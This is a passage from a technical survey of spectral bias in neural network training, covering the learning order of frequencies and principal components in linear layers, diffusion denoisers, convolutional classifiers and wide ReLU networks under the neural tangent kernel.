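One can also correct for the spectrum during training. In *The Local Low-Dimensionality of Natural Images*, Hénaff, Ballé and colleagues (2014) trained a bank of image filters and noticed that the gradient was much larger at low frequencies. They divided the gradient at each frequency by the typical amplitude of the images there, and training converged to the same result at least ten times faster. Their loss was more complicated than a squared error, but consider the same correction in a single linear layer trained with squared error. The amplitude is the square root of the variance,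 so it falls as 1/k, and dividing by it changes the learning rate of a wave from 1/k² to 1/k. This would make the frequency bias linear instead of quadratic. Removing the bias completely would require dividing by the variance.

### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, using a denoiser, a network trained to recover clean images from noisy copies. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (Wang and Pehlevan, 2025) solves the training dynamics exactly for linear denoisers with separate weights for each noise level.

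Let λ be the variance of the clean images along a mode and σ² the variance of the noise. The noisy input has variance λ + σ², but its covariance with the clean image is still λ, because the noise is independent of the image. The target gain is therefore

w* = λ/(λ + σ²),

which is close to 1 for modes well above the noise and close to 0 for modes well below it.

In a single layer, each mode converges at a rate proportional to λ + σ². Noise weakens the bias because all modes far below the noise level learn at nearly the same rate. For σ² = 1 and variances of 4, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, the relative learning times are 1, 2.5, 4 and 4.7. With two layers and small initial weights, the learning rate of each mode depends on the covariance instead, so the times are again close to 1, 4, 16 and 64. Wang and Pehlevan solved the two-layer case in which the second layer is the mirror image of the first. They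 measured how long each mode's strength took to reach the harmonic mean of its initial and final values, which is (ln 2)/(8ηλ) at learning rate η. When the initial strength is small, it has only doubled by then, so this time covers only the beginning of the S-curve.

The generated images depend on the denoiser at all noise levels. Wang and Pehlevan found that the time for their variance along each mode to approach the correct value is roughly proportional to 1/λ, even with a single layer. This scaling holds despite the noise because the levels that matter for a mode are those at which σ² is below λ, where the rate λ + σ² lies between λ and 2λ. At much higher noise levels, the target gain is almost zero, so a denoiser that starts near zero has little to learn.

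For natural images, 1/λ scales as k². Wang and Pehlevan suggest that this could explain why diffusion models often get details wrong, such as the joints of fingers. If training stops early, the coarse layout is already right but the fine structure is not.

### Sharing one filter across the image

Most image networks use convolutional layers. If the filter of such a layer is as wide as the image and wraps around at the edges, the layer multiplies each wave by its own constant, so its modes are waves whatever the images look like. Wang and Pehlevan show that a linear denoiser of this kind can generate only images with shift-invariant statistics, so it can't learn that faces appear in the middle of the image.

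With N pixels, a single convolutional layer learns each wave N times faster than an ordinary layer because every position contributes to the gradient of the shared filter. The speedup is the same for every wave, so the learning time is still proportional to 1/λ.

In practice, filters are much narrower than the image, often three pixels across. The weights of a narrow filter converge along the principal components of small patches, again with the high-variance components first. But each weight now affects many waves, so learning one patch component changes the whole spectrum of the generated images. Wang and Pehlevan have no formula for this case and instead simulated it using FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs, at 32 × 32 pixels. They separated the modes whose variance has to rise during training from those whose variance starts too high and has to fall.

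| Filter width in pixels | Learning time of rising modes | Learning time of fading modes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | λ^0.48 | λ^−0.21 |
| 7 | λ^0.01 | λ^−0.37 |
| 15 | λ^−0.28 | λ^−0.40 |
| 25 | λ^−0.30 | λ^−0.40 |

A filter seven pixels wide removes the order among the rising modes, and one three pixels wide reverses it, so that high-variance modes take longer. Even the widest filter gives an exponent far from −1. One likely reason is that the simulation measured variance along the principal components of faces, which aren't waves. The starting weights also affected the exponents.

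### What nonlinear diffusion models do

Wang and Pehlevan tested the law on nonlinear denoisers by generating images at intervals during training and measuring their variance along each principal component of the training data. The first denoiser was a deep fully connected network, with no shared filters. On artificial Gaussian data with 256 dimensions, the learning time was proportional to 1/λ^1.08. With 512 dimensions, the exponent was 1.05 for modes whose variance rose during training and 1.13 for those whose variance fell. The linear prediction therefore held even though the network violated several of its assumptions by having activation functions, ordinary starting weights and one set of weights for all noise levels.

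On the portraits, a larger network of the same type gave smaller exponents, 0.48 for 57 rising modes and 0.35 for 2,914 fading ones. Both fits leave out modes that started within a factor of two of their target, because their timing is unreliable. The modes were learned in the predicted order, with the outline of a face appearing well before the details. But a mode with 1/64 of the variance took only about 7 times as long by the first exponent and 4 times as long by the second. If the variance of these modes falls as 1/k², the learning time grows as k^0.96 or k^0.70, which is closer to linear than quadratic. Activation functions alone can't explain the difference, since the network trained on Gaussian data had them too. It could come from the structure in photographs that variances don't capture, or from the larger network.

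A convolutional U-Net, the standard design for image diffusion models, showed almost no bias on the same portraits. Early in training it generated small coherent patches without the outline of a face. All the rising modes then grew together, and the fading modes shrank together somewhat later, so the exponent was approximately zero. In the conference abstract of *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, Wang and Pehlevan described the power law as robust even for convolutional architectures, but the newer version of the paper limits it to fully connected networks.

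Narrow filters are probably one cause, because a local linear filter approximates the U-Net well early in training. The number of channels, or filters working in parallel in each layer, also matters. At every depth Wang and Pehlevan tried, networks with 4 channels learned the modes slowly and in a clear order, while networks with 128 channels learned them almost simultaneously. The theory in effect assumes that the network has as many channels as the image, which is three for a colour image. Some newer diffusion models work on compressed images with 64 or more channels, and Wang and Pehlevan expect the theory to be more relevant to them.

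A network's architecture can also create a preference for low spatial frequencies that isn't in the input. Wang and Pehlevan cite the deep image prior, a method that trains a convolutional network to turn a fixed pattern of noise into a single noisy photograph. The network fits the low frequencies first, so stopping training early gives a cleaner picture. The method fails when the noise in the photograph is also low-frequency.

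### When one wave can replace the others

A denoiser must reproduce every frequency component of an image accurately, because an error in one can't be corrected with another. A classifier outputs only one number per class, which it can compute from any component that distinguishes that class. Pinson, Lenaerts and Ginis (2023), in *Linear CNNs Discover the Statistical Structure of the Dataset*, show that this difference strongly affects which frequencies a convolutional network learns.

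The network has one convolutional layer with a single kernel as large as the image, followed by a fully connected layer with one output per class. It has no activation functions and starts from small random weights. In the simplest dataset, every image of a class is the same wave, and each class has a different frequency. The network learns each class along an S-curve in a time proportional to 1/s. For an image n pixels wide, the shared kernel makes learning n times faster. This factor is the square root of the number of pixels because only one of the two layers shares its weights. Learning is also slower by the same factor of √2 for every wave except the constant one.

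For waves with the variances found in natural images, this classifier's learning time grows linearly with frequency k. The output must be 1 whatever the wave's amplitude, so s is proportional to the amplitude, not the variance. If the amplitudes fall as 1/k and all classes are equally common, the learning times for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8. For a single fully connected layer, the ratio would still be 1 : 4 : 16 : 64, because its learning time depends only on the variance.

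The more interesting case is a class whose images contain several waves. Let κⱼ be the strength of wave j in the kernel, φⱼ its amplitude in the input pattern of the mode, and a the part of the covariance s that the network already reproduces. Pinson and colleagues find that, approximately,

d(κⱼ²)/dt ∝ κⱼ²·φⱼ·(s − a).

Every wave in the mode has the same factor s − a, so they all grow until their combined contribution reaches s. Until then, each grows exponentially at a rate set by its own amplitude. Suppose the pattern contains waves with k = 1, 2 and 4 and natural amplitudes of 1, ½ and ¼. While κ² grows 500-fold for the k = 1 wave, it grows about 22-fold for k = 2 and 5-fold for k = 4. If all three values of κ² started equal, the k = 2 value ends at 4 per cent of the k = 1 value, and the k = 4 value at 1 per cent. Longer training doesn't make the weaker waves grow further, because no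 error is left.

Pinson and colleagues call this a dominant frequency bias. It differs from the k² law in two ways. The network never learns most of the waves, whereas under the k² law it eventually learns them all. And the dominant wave is the one with the largest amplitude in the pattern that separates the classes, which is usually a low-frequency one in natural images but, as He and colleagues point out, needn't be.

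A fully connected network has no such competition, because its first layer can learn a mode's whole input pattern, with every wave in its correct proportion.

When several modes contain the same wave, the formula no longer holds exactly. A wave that the kernel learned for the first mode has an advantage when the network learns the next one, so frequencies that matter early tend to remain in the kernel. Pinson and colleagues saw this in a network trained on four shapes (a circle, an octagon, a square and a star). They also trained on four classes of CIFAR-10, where images within a class differ and the assumptions fail, and found that the kernel was still a mixture of a few dominant frequencies at each stage. A fully connected linear network learned all the modes of this dataset within about 18,000 examples and then began to overfit. The convolutional network needed many more examples but didn't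 overfit, possibly because it used so few frequencies.

Finally, they trained deep convolutional networks on all ten classes, with four convolutional layers and 8 × 8 kernels. A linear version and a version with ReLUs both learned the modes one after another and reached the same strengths on them, though the ReLU version learned more slowly. The ReLU version had a lower loss, so it must also have learned something that class averages don't capture. The experiment supports the claim about the order in which deep networks learn, but it is weaker evidence that they discard the other waves, because it tracked modes and not the frequencies in the kernels.

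### A penalty that favours few frequencies

A theorem about the end of training also predicts sparse frequencies. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied which combination of inputs the network settles on when a linear function can separate two classes perfectly. Their loss shrinks exponentially as an example moves further onto the correct side but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing as the network approaches this combination.

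A fully connected network with one output approaches the same linear function whatever its depth. This function has the smallest sum of squared coefficients among all linear functions that give every example an output of at least 1 on the correct side.

A convolutional network with L layers and full-width filters behaves differently. Gradient descent favours small weights, and Gunasekar and colleagues work out what that implies for each wave. The coefficient β of a wave is the product of L numbers, one from each layer. The cheapest way to build it is to give every layer the same share, |β|^(1/L), at a cost of L·|β|^(2/L) in squared weights. Adding up the waves gives the penalty

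|β₁|^(2/L) + |β₂|^(2/L) + …,

known as an ℓ(2/L) penalty. Compare a solution that uses one wave with coefficient 1 to a solution that uses four waves with coefficient ½ each. The sum of squares is 1 for both. With two layers the penalty is 1 for the single wave and 2 for the four waves, and with four layers it is 1 and 2.8. As L grows, the penalty approaches a simple count of the waves in use.

This penalty treats all frequencies alike, since exchanging the coefficients of a low and a high frequency leaves it unchanged. Any preference for low frequencies must therefore come from the images, because a frequency with a larger amplitude in the images needs a smaller coefficient to produce the same output.

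Suppose one class consists of a single image with waves k = 1, 2 and 4 of amplitude 1, ½ and ¼, and the other class is its negative. In a fully connected network, the three waves contribute 76, 19 and 5 per cent of the output. These shares are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so the final solution has a quadratic bias towards low spatial frequencies. A two-layer convolutional network uses only the slowest wave. With three or more layers, the penalty has many local minima, and Gunasekar and colleagues prove only that the network converges to a stationary point, where no small change lowers the penalty to first order. In this example, using any one of the three waves alone gives a stationary point. A deep convolutional network could therefore rely entirely on the fastest wave without contradicting the theorem, and which wave it uses depends on the course of training.

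The two sparsity results cover different conditions. Pinson and colleagues use a squared loss and several outputs, and their argument depends on small initial weights. Gunasekar and colleagues allow almost any initial weights, but they assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and gradients converge in direction. Their result describes the limit of infinite training time and gives no learning times. They also leave open the case of narrow filters, which removed or reversed the order of learning in Wang and Pehlevan's simulations.

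## Wide ReLU networks that learn waves on a circle

A linear network can treat the waves in an image differently from one another, but its output is always a linear function of the pixels. A ReLU network's output can rise and fall many times as the input changes, so from here on k denotes the function frequency. In the simplest case, the learning time again grows as k², but the statistics of photographs are not the cause.

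Rahaman and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2018, trained deep ReLU networks on sums of sine waves over the interval from 0 to 1 and tracked the Fourier coefficients of the output. Kalvankar recounts that the networks learned the slow waves first, even when the fast ones had larger amplitudes. When Rahaman and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights of trained networks, the slow part of the learned function changed less than the fast part. They also bounded how quickly the Fourier transform of a ReLU network falls off with frequency. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* that this analysis gives no explicit prediction of how fast training converges, which their own paper provides.

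### A network that is linear in its weights

Let f(θ) be the output of a network for an input at angle θ on a circle, and let g(θ) be the list of slopes of that output with respect to every weight, taken at the starting weights. If training changes the weights from v₀ to v and the change is small, then

f(θ) ≈ f₀(θ) + g(θ)·(v − v₀).

This model is linear in the weights, with the list g(θ) in place of the input, but it isn't linear in θ because g(θ) can depend on θ in a complicated way. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, the approximation stays accurate throughout training because many weights contribute to the change in the output, so each one has to move only slightly.

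The *neural tangent kernel*, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the product

K(θ, θ′) = g(θ)·g(θ′).

It measures how much a gradient step on an example at θ′ also changes the output at θ. Let r(θ) be the output minus the target. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the weights change at a rate of minus the average of r(θ′)g(θ′) over the training examples. Multiplying by g(θ) gives the change in the output, so

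dr(θ)/dt = −average over θ′ of K(θ, θ′)·r(θ′).

On the circle, one can solve this equation by hand. The random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so in the limit of infinite width K depends only on the angle between θ and θ′. If the training inputs are spread evenly, the average turns cos kθ into λₖcos kθ for some constant λₖ, because the sine terms cancel. The same cancellation makes waves the principal components of shift-invariant images. The error in each wave therefore shrinks as e^(−λₖt), independently of the other waves, and the network has half learned the wave at t ≈ 0.69/λₖ.

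The constant λₖ is also the variance of the slopes g along the direction that produces wave k. It plays the same role as the input variance λ in a single linear layer.

### Where the square comes from

Kalvankar calculates the kernel for a two-layer ReLU network in which every weight is trainable and the hidden units' biases (constants added before the ReLU) start at zero. For two inputs an angle δ apart, with δ between 0 and π, it is

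K(δ) = (1/2π)·[sin δ + 2(π − δ)cos δ + (π − δ)].

The resulting rates are

λₖ = (k² + 3)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k from 2 upwards,

λₖ = 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 upwards.

For odd k, the learning time is exactly proportional to k², so the wave with k = 9 takes nine times as long to learn as the one with k = 3. For even k, the learning time only approaches this proportionality as k grows, and it deviates considerably at the lowest frequencies.

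| Function frequency k | Rate λₖ | Time until half learned | Time relative to the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.351 | 2.0 | |
| 2 | 0.0788 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.00856 | 81 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 0.00171 | 405 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 0.000404 | 1,718 | 4.2 |

The quadratic dependence on frequency comes from the sharp corner in the ReLU. Training can change a hidden unit's contribution to the output either by changing the strength of its corner, which adds a function with a corner, or by moving the corner, which adds a function with a jump. The Fourier amplitudes of a corner fall as 1/k² and those of a jump as 1/k. Since λₖ is a variance, it depends on the squares of these amplitudes, so corners contribute 1/k⁴ and jumps contribute 1/k², which dominates at high frequencies.

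In the formula for even k, the output weights, which can only change the strength of a corner, contribute 2 to the numerator, k² + 3, and the hidden units' input weights contribute the remaining k² + 1. If only the output weights were trained, the learning time for even k would grow as k⁴. A smooth activation function has no corner to move, so its rates eventually fall faster than any power of k.

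Without biases, each hidden unit computes a multiple of max(cos(θ − a), 0) for some angle a. This function contains a constant, the wave with k = 1 and waves of even frequency, but no odd frequency above 1. Basri and colleagues prove that such a network can't represent cos 3θ at any width. When they trained one on 51 points from that curve, it passed through every point using only even frequencies, but was far off between the points.

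### More dimensions and uneven data

The exponent 2 also depends on the inputs lying on a circle. If the inputs have d coordinates and are spread evenly over a sphere, where d = 2 is the circle and d = 3 an ordinary sphere, spherical harmonics replace the waves. A jump still carries a total variance proportional to 1/k² at frequency k, but for d > 2 this variance is divided among more harmonics. The circle has two waves for each frequency, an ordinary sphere has 2k + 1 harmonics, and in general the number grows as k^(d − 2). Each harmonic therefore has a variance proportional to 1/k^d, and its learning time grows as k^d.

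Doubling the frequency multiplies the training time of a wide ReLU network by 4 on the circle, 8 on an ordinary sphere and 1,024 on a sphere in ten dimensions. The frequency bias of these networks is therefore quadratic only when the inputs lie on a circle or another one-dimensional set.

Basri and colleagues tested both exponents. They trained networks on one pure wave or harmonic at a time and counted the passes through the data until the error fell to 5 per cent of its starting value. In the tests on deep networks, the circle or sphere lay at a random angle in a 30-dimensional space.

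| Network | Inputs | Exponent in the two-layer theory | Measured exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two layers, no biases, even k | Circle | 2 | 2.15 |
| Two layers | Circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Five hidden layers | Circle | 2 | 1.94 |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | Circle | 2 | 2.11 |
| Two layers, no biases, even k | Sphere | 3 | 2.74 |
| Two layers | Sphere | 3 | 2.87 |
| Ten hidden layers with skip connections | Sphere | 3 | 3.13 |

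These exponents are much better evidence than a single pair of learning times, because each comes from a range of frequencies. The deep networks had only 256 units per layer and aren't covered by the theory, yet they came as close to the predicted exponent as the wide two-layer networks did. A ten-layer network with a classification loss gave an exponent of 2.34 on the circle. The 30 surrounding dimensions made no visible difference, so the dimension that matters is that of the set on which the data lie.

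In another example from the same paper, a network learning the sum of two waves with k = 4 and k = 14 had fitted the k = 4 wave after 50 passes and the whole function only after about 22,000. The ratio is about 440, whereas the formula for a two-layer network predicts about 15. But the comparison doesn't apply the same error threshold to both waves, so it illustrates the order in which they are learned and can't be used to estimate an exponent.

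Real data are rarely spread evenly. If more of the training inputs lie on one side of the circle, the average in the learning equation gives that side more weight, and pure waves are no longer the modes. Kalvankar describes a follow-up by Basri, Galun and others on this case, *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020). With uneven data, the modes can oscillate locally, and the network can learn fine detail sooner where the data are dense.

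In a region small enough that the density of inputs is nearly constant, the density multiplies the speed of learning, so the learning time is roughly proportional to k^d divided by the local density. On the circle, where d = 2, the network takes as long to learn a wave of frequency k in a region with a quarter as many examples as it takes to learn one of frequency 2k in the denser region. Learning time is thus inversely proportional to how often inputs occur, as it is for rare features in a linear network, but grows with the function's frequency to the power d.

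### Penalties on slope and curvature

Zhang, Xu, Luo and colleagues built a simpler model, the linear frequency principle, in *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019). For one-dimensional inputs, the error in a wave of frequency k shrinks at the rate

A/k² + B/k⁴,

where A and B depend on the sizes of the starting weights. The first term comes from moving the corners and the second from changing their strength. The two terms are equal at k = √(B/A). If B is 100 times A, going from k = 1 to k = 2 multiplies the learning time by 15.5, and going from k = 40 to k = 80 multiplies it by 4.2. A single network can therefore follow something close to a fourth-power law for slow waves and a quadratic law for fast ones.

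The same rates determine which function the network learns when many fit the training data. In a model that is linear in its weights, gradient descent reaches the fit that needs the smallest total change in the weights. If the output starts at zero, this fit minimises the sum of cₖ²/(A/k² + B/k⁴) over all waves, where cₖ is the amplitude of wave k.

With only the A term, the penalty is proportional to the sum of k²cₖ², which measures the mean squared slope, and the function that minimises it joins neighbouring data points with straight lines. With only the B term, the penalty is proportional to the sum of k⁴cₖ², which measures the mean squared curvature. The function that minimises it is a cubic spline, the smooth curve a thin flexible strip would follow if pinned at the data points. With both terms, the penalty is close to a curvature penalty for slow waves and close to a slope penalty for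 fast waves.

In one example, Basri and colleagues trained a deep network on points with a gap in the middle, and it bridged the gap with a slow wave instead of a more direct curve. A pure slope penalty would have produced a straight line across the gap. A penalty on curvature fits this result better, although the model doesn't cover deep networks.

The slope penalty also appears in their bound on the error for new data. For a target made of waves with amplitudes αₖ and for n training examples, the bound is approximately

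√(2π·(sum of αₖ²k²)/n).

For a single wave of frequency k, the bound grows in proportion to k, so a wave of twice the frequency needs four times as many examples for the same guarantee. The number of examples needed for the guarantee, like the training time, therefore grows quadratically with the function's frequency.

### Other features give other orders

The tangent kernel reduces the question of frequency bias to one about a fixed set of features. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (Wang and Gu, October 2026) starts with such features. Its model is a weighted sum of fixed functions, and gradient descent trains only the weights. Under assumptions about how quickly the Fourier coefficients of these functions and of the target fall off, Wang and Gu prove that at every moment of training, the model's amplitude at frequency k, divided by the target's, goes to zero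 as k grows.

Part of this apparent spectral bias may have nothing to do with learning speed. A model can have a small amplitude at high frequencies because it learns them slowly or because it can't represent them. In one experiment, Wang and Gu used the first twelve Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials of increasing degree, scaled so that all have the same size and none overlap. After 2,000 steps, the share of the target that the model had reproduced was on average 4.1 times as large at low frequencies as at high ones. With this scaling, everything the polynomials can represent converges at the same rate, so the whole gap comes from what they can't represent, and further training wouldn't close it.

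To separate the two effects, Wang and Gu measure progress towards the best approximation that the model can reach. If the features are waves of equal size, all frequencies then converge at the same rate, so gradient descent by itself does not favour low frequencies. At a step size of 0.01, for example, every error shrinks by 1 per cent per step. If wave k is instead scaled down by (1 + k)^p, its rate falls as 1/(1 + k)^(2p). At high frequencies, p = 1 gives a quadratic law and p = ½ gives a linear one.

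Most features aren't pure waves, so each frequency is spread over several modes with different rates. Wang and Gu derive upper and lower bounds on the learning time for these cases. If the upper bound for one wave is below the lower bound for another, the first is certain to be learned sooner. They compared 32 frequencies using 64 Legendre polynomials in their usual scaling, and the bounds proved the order for 206 of the 496 pairs, always with the lower frequency first. The remaining pairs may follow the same order, but the bounds are too loose to prove it.

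They also trained the model on two waves at once. When one frequency was 19 times the other, the slower wave came within 10 per cent of its limit and stayed there from step 6, and the faster one did so from step 111, 18.5 times as many steps. When one frequency was 6.2 times the other, the steps were 29 and 181, also a ratio of 6.2. Two ratios are little evidence for an exponent, but one would expect learning time to grow linearly with frequency here, because faster waves need Legendre polynomials of higher degree, and in the usual scaling the mean square of a Legendre polynomial falls roughly in inverse proportion to its degree.

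Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (August 2026) reach a similar conclusion for very deep networks in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. They study smooth activation functions such as sine and tanh, and let the width go to infinity before the depth. For most starting weights, a deep network of this kind loses information about how similar two inputs were. At one critical setting, the similarity remains after any number of layers, and Combette and colleagues prove that the tangent kernel then becomes proportional to this remaining similarity.

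For inputs of moderate size, that similarity is close to the similarity between the raw inputs, so the network learns fastest along the principal modes of the dataset. An extremely deep nonlinear network therefore learns its modes in the same order as a single linear layer trained on the same inputs, each scaled to length 1.

Whether low frequencies come first then depends on how the inputs encode the data. Suppose the network doesn't receive a number x directly but a long list of values sin(wx + b), where each b is random and the frequencies w are drawn from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Combette and colleagues find that the rate for a wave of frequency k is proportional to

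e^(−(k − μ)²/2σ²) + e^(−(k + μ)²/2σ²).

With μ = 0, the network learns low frequencies first, but learning time does not follow a power law in k. For σ = 8, doubling k from 8 to 16 makes learning take 4.5 times as long, and doubling it again makes it take 400 times as long. With μ = 20 and the same σ, the order changes, and a wave with k = 4 takes about seven times as long to learn as one with k = 20.

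Their simulations support the link between kernel and similarity, provided the initial weight matrices are orthogonal (rotations, up to a common scale). Ordinary random matrices add fluctuations that grow with depth and become large once the number of layers approaches the width. The proof shows that not every wide network has a k² law, but it excludes ReLU, so it doesn't replace the k² law for ReLU networks.

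### When the kernel changes during training

A network of realistic width departs from the theory because its initial kernel differs randomly from the infinite-width kernel, and because training then changes that initial kernel. The random difference is easier to handle. Kalvankar proves that, for any fixed set of low frequencies, this difference shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of hidden units. Training on a finite random sample of points causes an error that shrinks in the same way with the number of points.

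Such errors affect fast waves more because their rates are so small. An error of 0.001 hardly matters for k = 1, where the rate is 0.351, but it is more than half the rate for k = 8.

To check the predictions at low frequencies, Kalvankar divided the error in each of a selected set of waves by its predicted λₖ during training, which should make those waves converge at the same speed. Before the correction, the fastest selected wave converged more than 300 times as fast as the slowest. After the correction, the corresponding measure of spread was 2.3 with 1,024 training points and 1.1 with 32,768, where 1 would mean equal speeds. The predicted rates therefore account for nearly all of the bias as long as the kernel stays fixed. Waves outside the selected set stayed as slow as before.

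No comparable theory exists for a kernel that changes, so Kalvankar compared fixed and changing kernels by experiment. The changing kernel reached a lower loss with 128 or 256 hidden units and had a small advantage with 512. With 1,024, the fixed kernel did better.

In these runs, feature learning changed the kernel in a way that reinforced the preference for low frequencies. At 128 units, the kernel's strength on the constant and on the wave with k = 1 grew by a large factor during training, while its strength on fast waves stayed low. Feature learning could therefore make the gap between the slowest waves and the rest wider than k². Several of the faster waves also stopped being modes of the kernel early in training and only partly recovered, so they no longer had a single rate. Early in training, the network still learned the slower waves first.

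Basri and colleagues' results with deep networks suggest that the exponent is more robust than this. Their networks were only 256 units wide, but learning times still grew roughly as k². However, each network learned a single wave, while Kalvankar's networks learned several at once, and a kernel that strengthens some waves at the expense of others has more effect when a network is learning several.

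### What the theory shares with deep linear networks

In both theories the problem splits into modes that the network learns independently, at speeds set by a spectrum. With a fixed kernel, each wave follows du/dt = λ(w* − u). A single linear layer follows the same equation, as does a deep linear network with large initial weights, apart from a constant factor.

The k² law still doesn't follow from the theory of deep linear networks. If such a network receives a point on the circle as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), it can't produce waves with a frequency above k = 1. Its tangent kernel in the large-start regime is proportional to cos δ, so the rate is zero for every frequency except k = 1. The nonzero rates for k = 2 and above come only from the ReLU.

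The k² law also implies nothing about deep linear networks that start from small weights, because their learning times depend on the target as well. This is why, in the linear image classifiers, waves whose amplitudes fall as 1/k take time proportional to k² to learn with one layer, but proportional to k with two layers and small initial weights.

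## Nonlinear image classifiers

Nobody can write down the function that separates photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, so an image classifier's learning times can't be calculated the way Basri and colleagues calculated them for waves on a circle. Researchers can still test whether a classifier learns the high-variance directions of its images first, as a single linear layer would. Hacohen and Weinshall (2022) tested this in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* to explain an earlier finding that convolutional networks with different architectures and starting weights learn to classify the images of a dataset in much the same order.

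### A theorem for wide linear networks

Their main theorem is about a deep linear network with L very wide layers and random starting weights of roughly the size that practitioners use. Let w be the column of the network's overall matrix that multiplies one principal component of the images, with starting value w₀ and ideal value w*. After t steps of size η,

w ≈ (1 − ηLd)ᵗ·w₀ + [1 − (1 − ηLd)ᵗ]·w*,

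where d is the variance of the component times the number of training examples. This is the large-start regime, so the learning time is inversely proportional to the variance and doesn't depend on the labels. Depth speeds up all components by the same factor.

The approximation gets worse as training goes on. A second theorem covers a later period, when the layers have begun to change the balance between the outputs. The rate for each component still contains d as a factor, but the formula is no longer a simple exponential. In a simulation with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, the first approximation held until about when test accuracy peaked.

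Hacohen and Weinshall prove a more limited result for ReLU networks. They train only the first of two layers and assume that the inputs x and −x are equally likely. Each ReLU then passes half of the inputs, and by symmetry that half has the same covariance matrix as the whole. At the beginning of training, the network therefore follows the same kind of equation as a linear one, and the variances of the images again determine the rates of learning.

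### Which images come first

A nonlinear network has no overall matrix to track, so Hacohen and Weinshall tracked individual images. They trained many copies of a network and scored each image by the share of copies and epochs in which the network classified it correctly. Images that the networks learn early get high scores. The scores from linear and convolutional networks had a correlation of 0.85.

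They also counted how many leading principal components a linear classifier needs to classify a given image correctly. For 100 convolutional networks trained on the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, this number had a correlation of −0.93 with the score, so the networks tended to learn an image earlier if fewer leading components were enough to classify it.

Correlations like these could arise because some images, such as a clear picture of a cat, may be easy for any classifier, so a test on altered images is more informative. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 convolutional networks on five kinds of small mammal and tested them on images reduced to their leading components. Accuracy peaked after a few epochs and then fell on images with 1 or 10 components, but kept rising for longer on those with 100 or 1,000. The networks apparently relied on the strongest components at first and came to depend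 on weaker ones later.

### Changing the components

In another experiment, Hacohen and Weinshall changed which components determined the label. They took two classes of images, found the best linear separator using only the first P components, and switched the label of every image on the wrong side of it, so that those components were enough to classify every image. Convolutional networks learned these labels faster for P = 10 than for P = 50, and faster for P = 50 than for P = 500. Hacohen and Weinshall found the same order when they shuffled the labels before the procedure, so that the classes no longer corresponded to cats and dogs. This is good evidence that the components themselves matter, although a separator that uses 500 directions is also more complicated than one that uses 10.

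The result suggests why networks usually take longer to fit random labels than real ones. Real classes tend to differ along strong components, whereas a network can fit random labels only by also using weak components. This seems to be the whole explanation in two-layer linear networks, because they took equally long to fit real and random labels when the images were whitened.

Hacohen and Weinshall also amplified either the strongest or the weakest 1.5 per cent of the components tenfold. Stopping training early improved accuracy on ordinary test images more when they had amplified the weakest components. They had predicted this because they assumed that the weak components of natural images are mostly noise.

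That assumption is only partly right. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the first 16 components of CIFAR-10 hold about 72 per cent of the variance, and that a network can use them to fit at least 99 per cent of the training images but generalizes poorly. Some directions with very little variance help with classification, so a network that learns high-variance components first is not learning the most useful ones first.

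Whitening the images removes the differences in variance. Hacohen and Weinshall trained two collections of ten networks and measured how closely their learning orders matched. For linear networks, the match was very close on ordinary images but broke down on whitened ones. For VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, whitening CIFAR-10 had a much smaller effect, except among the 20 per cent of images learned fastest, where the correlation fell by half. Variance therefore explains much of the early order in a convolutional network, but something else keeps the later order consistent.

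Function frequency is one candidate explanation for the learning order. If the nearest neighbours of an image mostly belong to other classes, the boundary between classes has to bend around it, which requires high function frequencies. Hacohen and Weinshall compared the share of neighbours from the same class with the learning order. With distances measured in pixels, the correlation was about 0.5 on three smaller datasets and 0.01 on a 20-class subset of ImageNet. With distances measured in the last hidden layer, it was between 0.54 and 0.85. But training shapes the hidden layer, so distances in it can't explain the learning order before that layer formed.

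### An exponent for fully connected networks

These experiments establish an order of learning but no exponent, because none of them plots learning time against variance. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) reports an exponent for three-layer ReLU networks without convolutions. The inputs were either Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, and the targets were Hermite polynomials of increasing complexity. For each polynomial, the theory predicts an eigenvalue λ, the rate at which a network with a fixed kernel would learn it. The networks in the experiment could change their hidden layers, and the training time needed to reach an error of 0.1 was proportional to 1/√λ.

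A fixed kernel would give 1/λ. One would expect the square root from a deep *linear* network with small starting weights if all targets have the same size, as in the task of comparing a rectangle's sides. The nonlinear networks seem to follow the same rule, with the kernel's eigenvalue in place of the input variance.

If the target were a single wave in a natural image, scaled to a fixed size, the learning time should grow roughly as k instead of k², as it does for two-layer linear image classifiers.

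There seems to be no comparable measurement for a convolutional classifier. It would be unsafe to assume the same exponent, because Wang and Pehlevan found an exponent of about zero for a convolutional denoiser and clearly larger ones for fully connected denoisers.

### The average answer comes before any component

Before a network learns to tell images apart, it often learns to give the same answer to all of them. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, trained convolutional networks on eight classes of MNIST digits to switch on a particular set of outputs for each digit. Early in training, the outputs moved towards the average target for every image. With a squared loss, this average is the best answer for a network that ignores its input.

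Linear theory predicts this once the network has bias terms, even though the theory is based on directions in the data and the network is ignoring the data. A bias works like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, which makes it a feature with an occurrence frequency of 1.

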